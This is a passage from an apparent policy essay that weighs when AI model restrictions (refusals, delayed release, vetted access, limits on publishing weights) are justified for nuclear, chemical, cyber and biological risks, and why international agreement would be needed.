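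Restricting models is mostly unnecessary for nuclear weapons because fissile material is controlled, and trying to keep bomb physics from a state that employs physicists would be futile. The exception is a model that could design a cheaper way to enrich uranium. Export controls on its unpublished weights would make sense, as would a developer's decision not to publish them.

In chemistry, refusals and user checks on hosted models are useful if they block little ordinary work. There is little evidence so far that a ban on publishing weights would add enough protection to justify its drawbacks. Better controls on precursors and better security at chemical plants would reduce the risk from every model, including those already public.

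Restrictions on hacking capability run out soonest, and they also buy the time that people can use best. Holding a model back for some months is useful if people spend those months fixing vulnerabilities, and it may be necessary when the model can exploit flaws that nobody has fixed. Holding it back permanently would be futile because open models catch up, and harmful because defenders need the same skill. It also matters who gets access first. In Executive Order 14409, the president told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations are the least able to use a head start on their own, but the order provided no new money.

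The case for a lasting restriction is strongest in biology. The knowledge is narrower than in hacking, most defenders can do without it, the later barriers have large gaps, and a single failure could kill millions. For these reasons, filtering, vetted access for researchers and a higher bar for publishing weights are all useful. Whether they are necessary depends on evidence that does not yet exist, above all from a laboratory trial with current models. If such a trial found that models made novices several times more likely to succeed, and DNA suppliers were still shipping orders to customers they had not vetted, publishing the weights of such a model would be hard to defend.

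Even then, one country could not impose the restriction alone, because a developer in another country could publish an equivalent model. The restriction would need the agreement of the few companies, several of them Chinese, that can train such a model. Their number will grow as training gets cheaper, so an agreement would be easiest to reach early, when the evidence for it is weakest.
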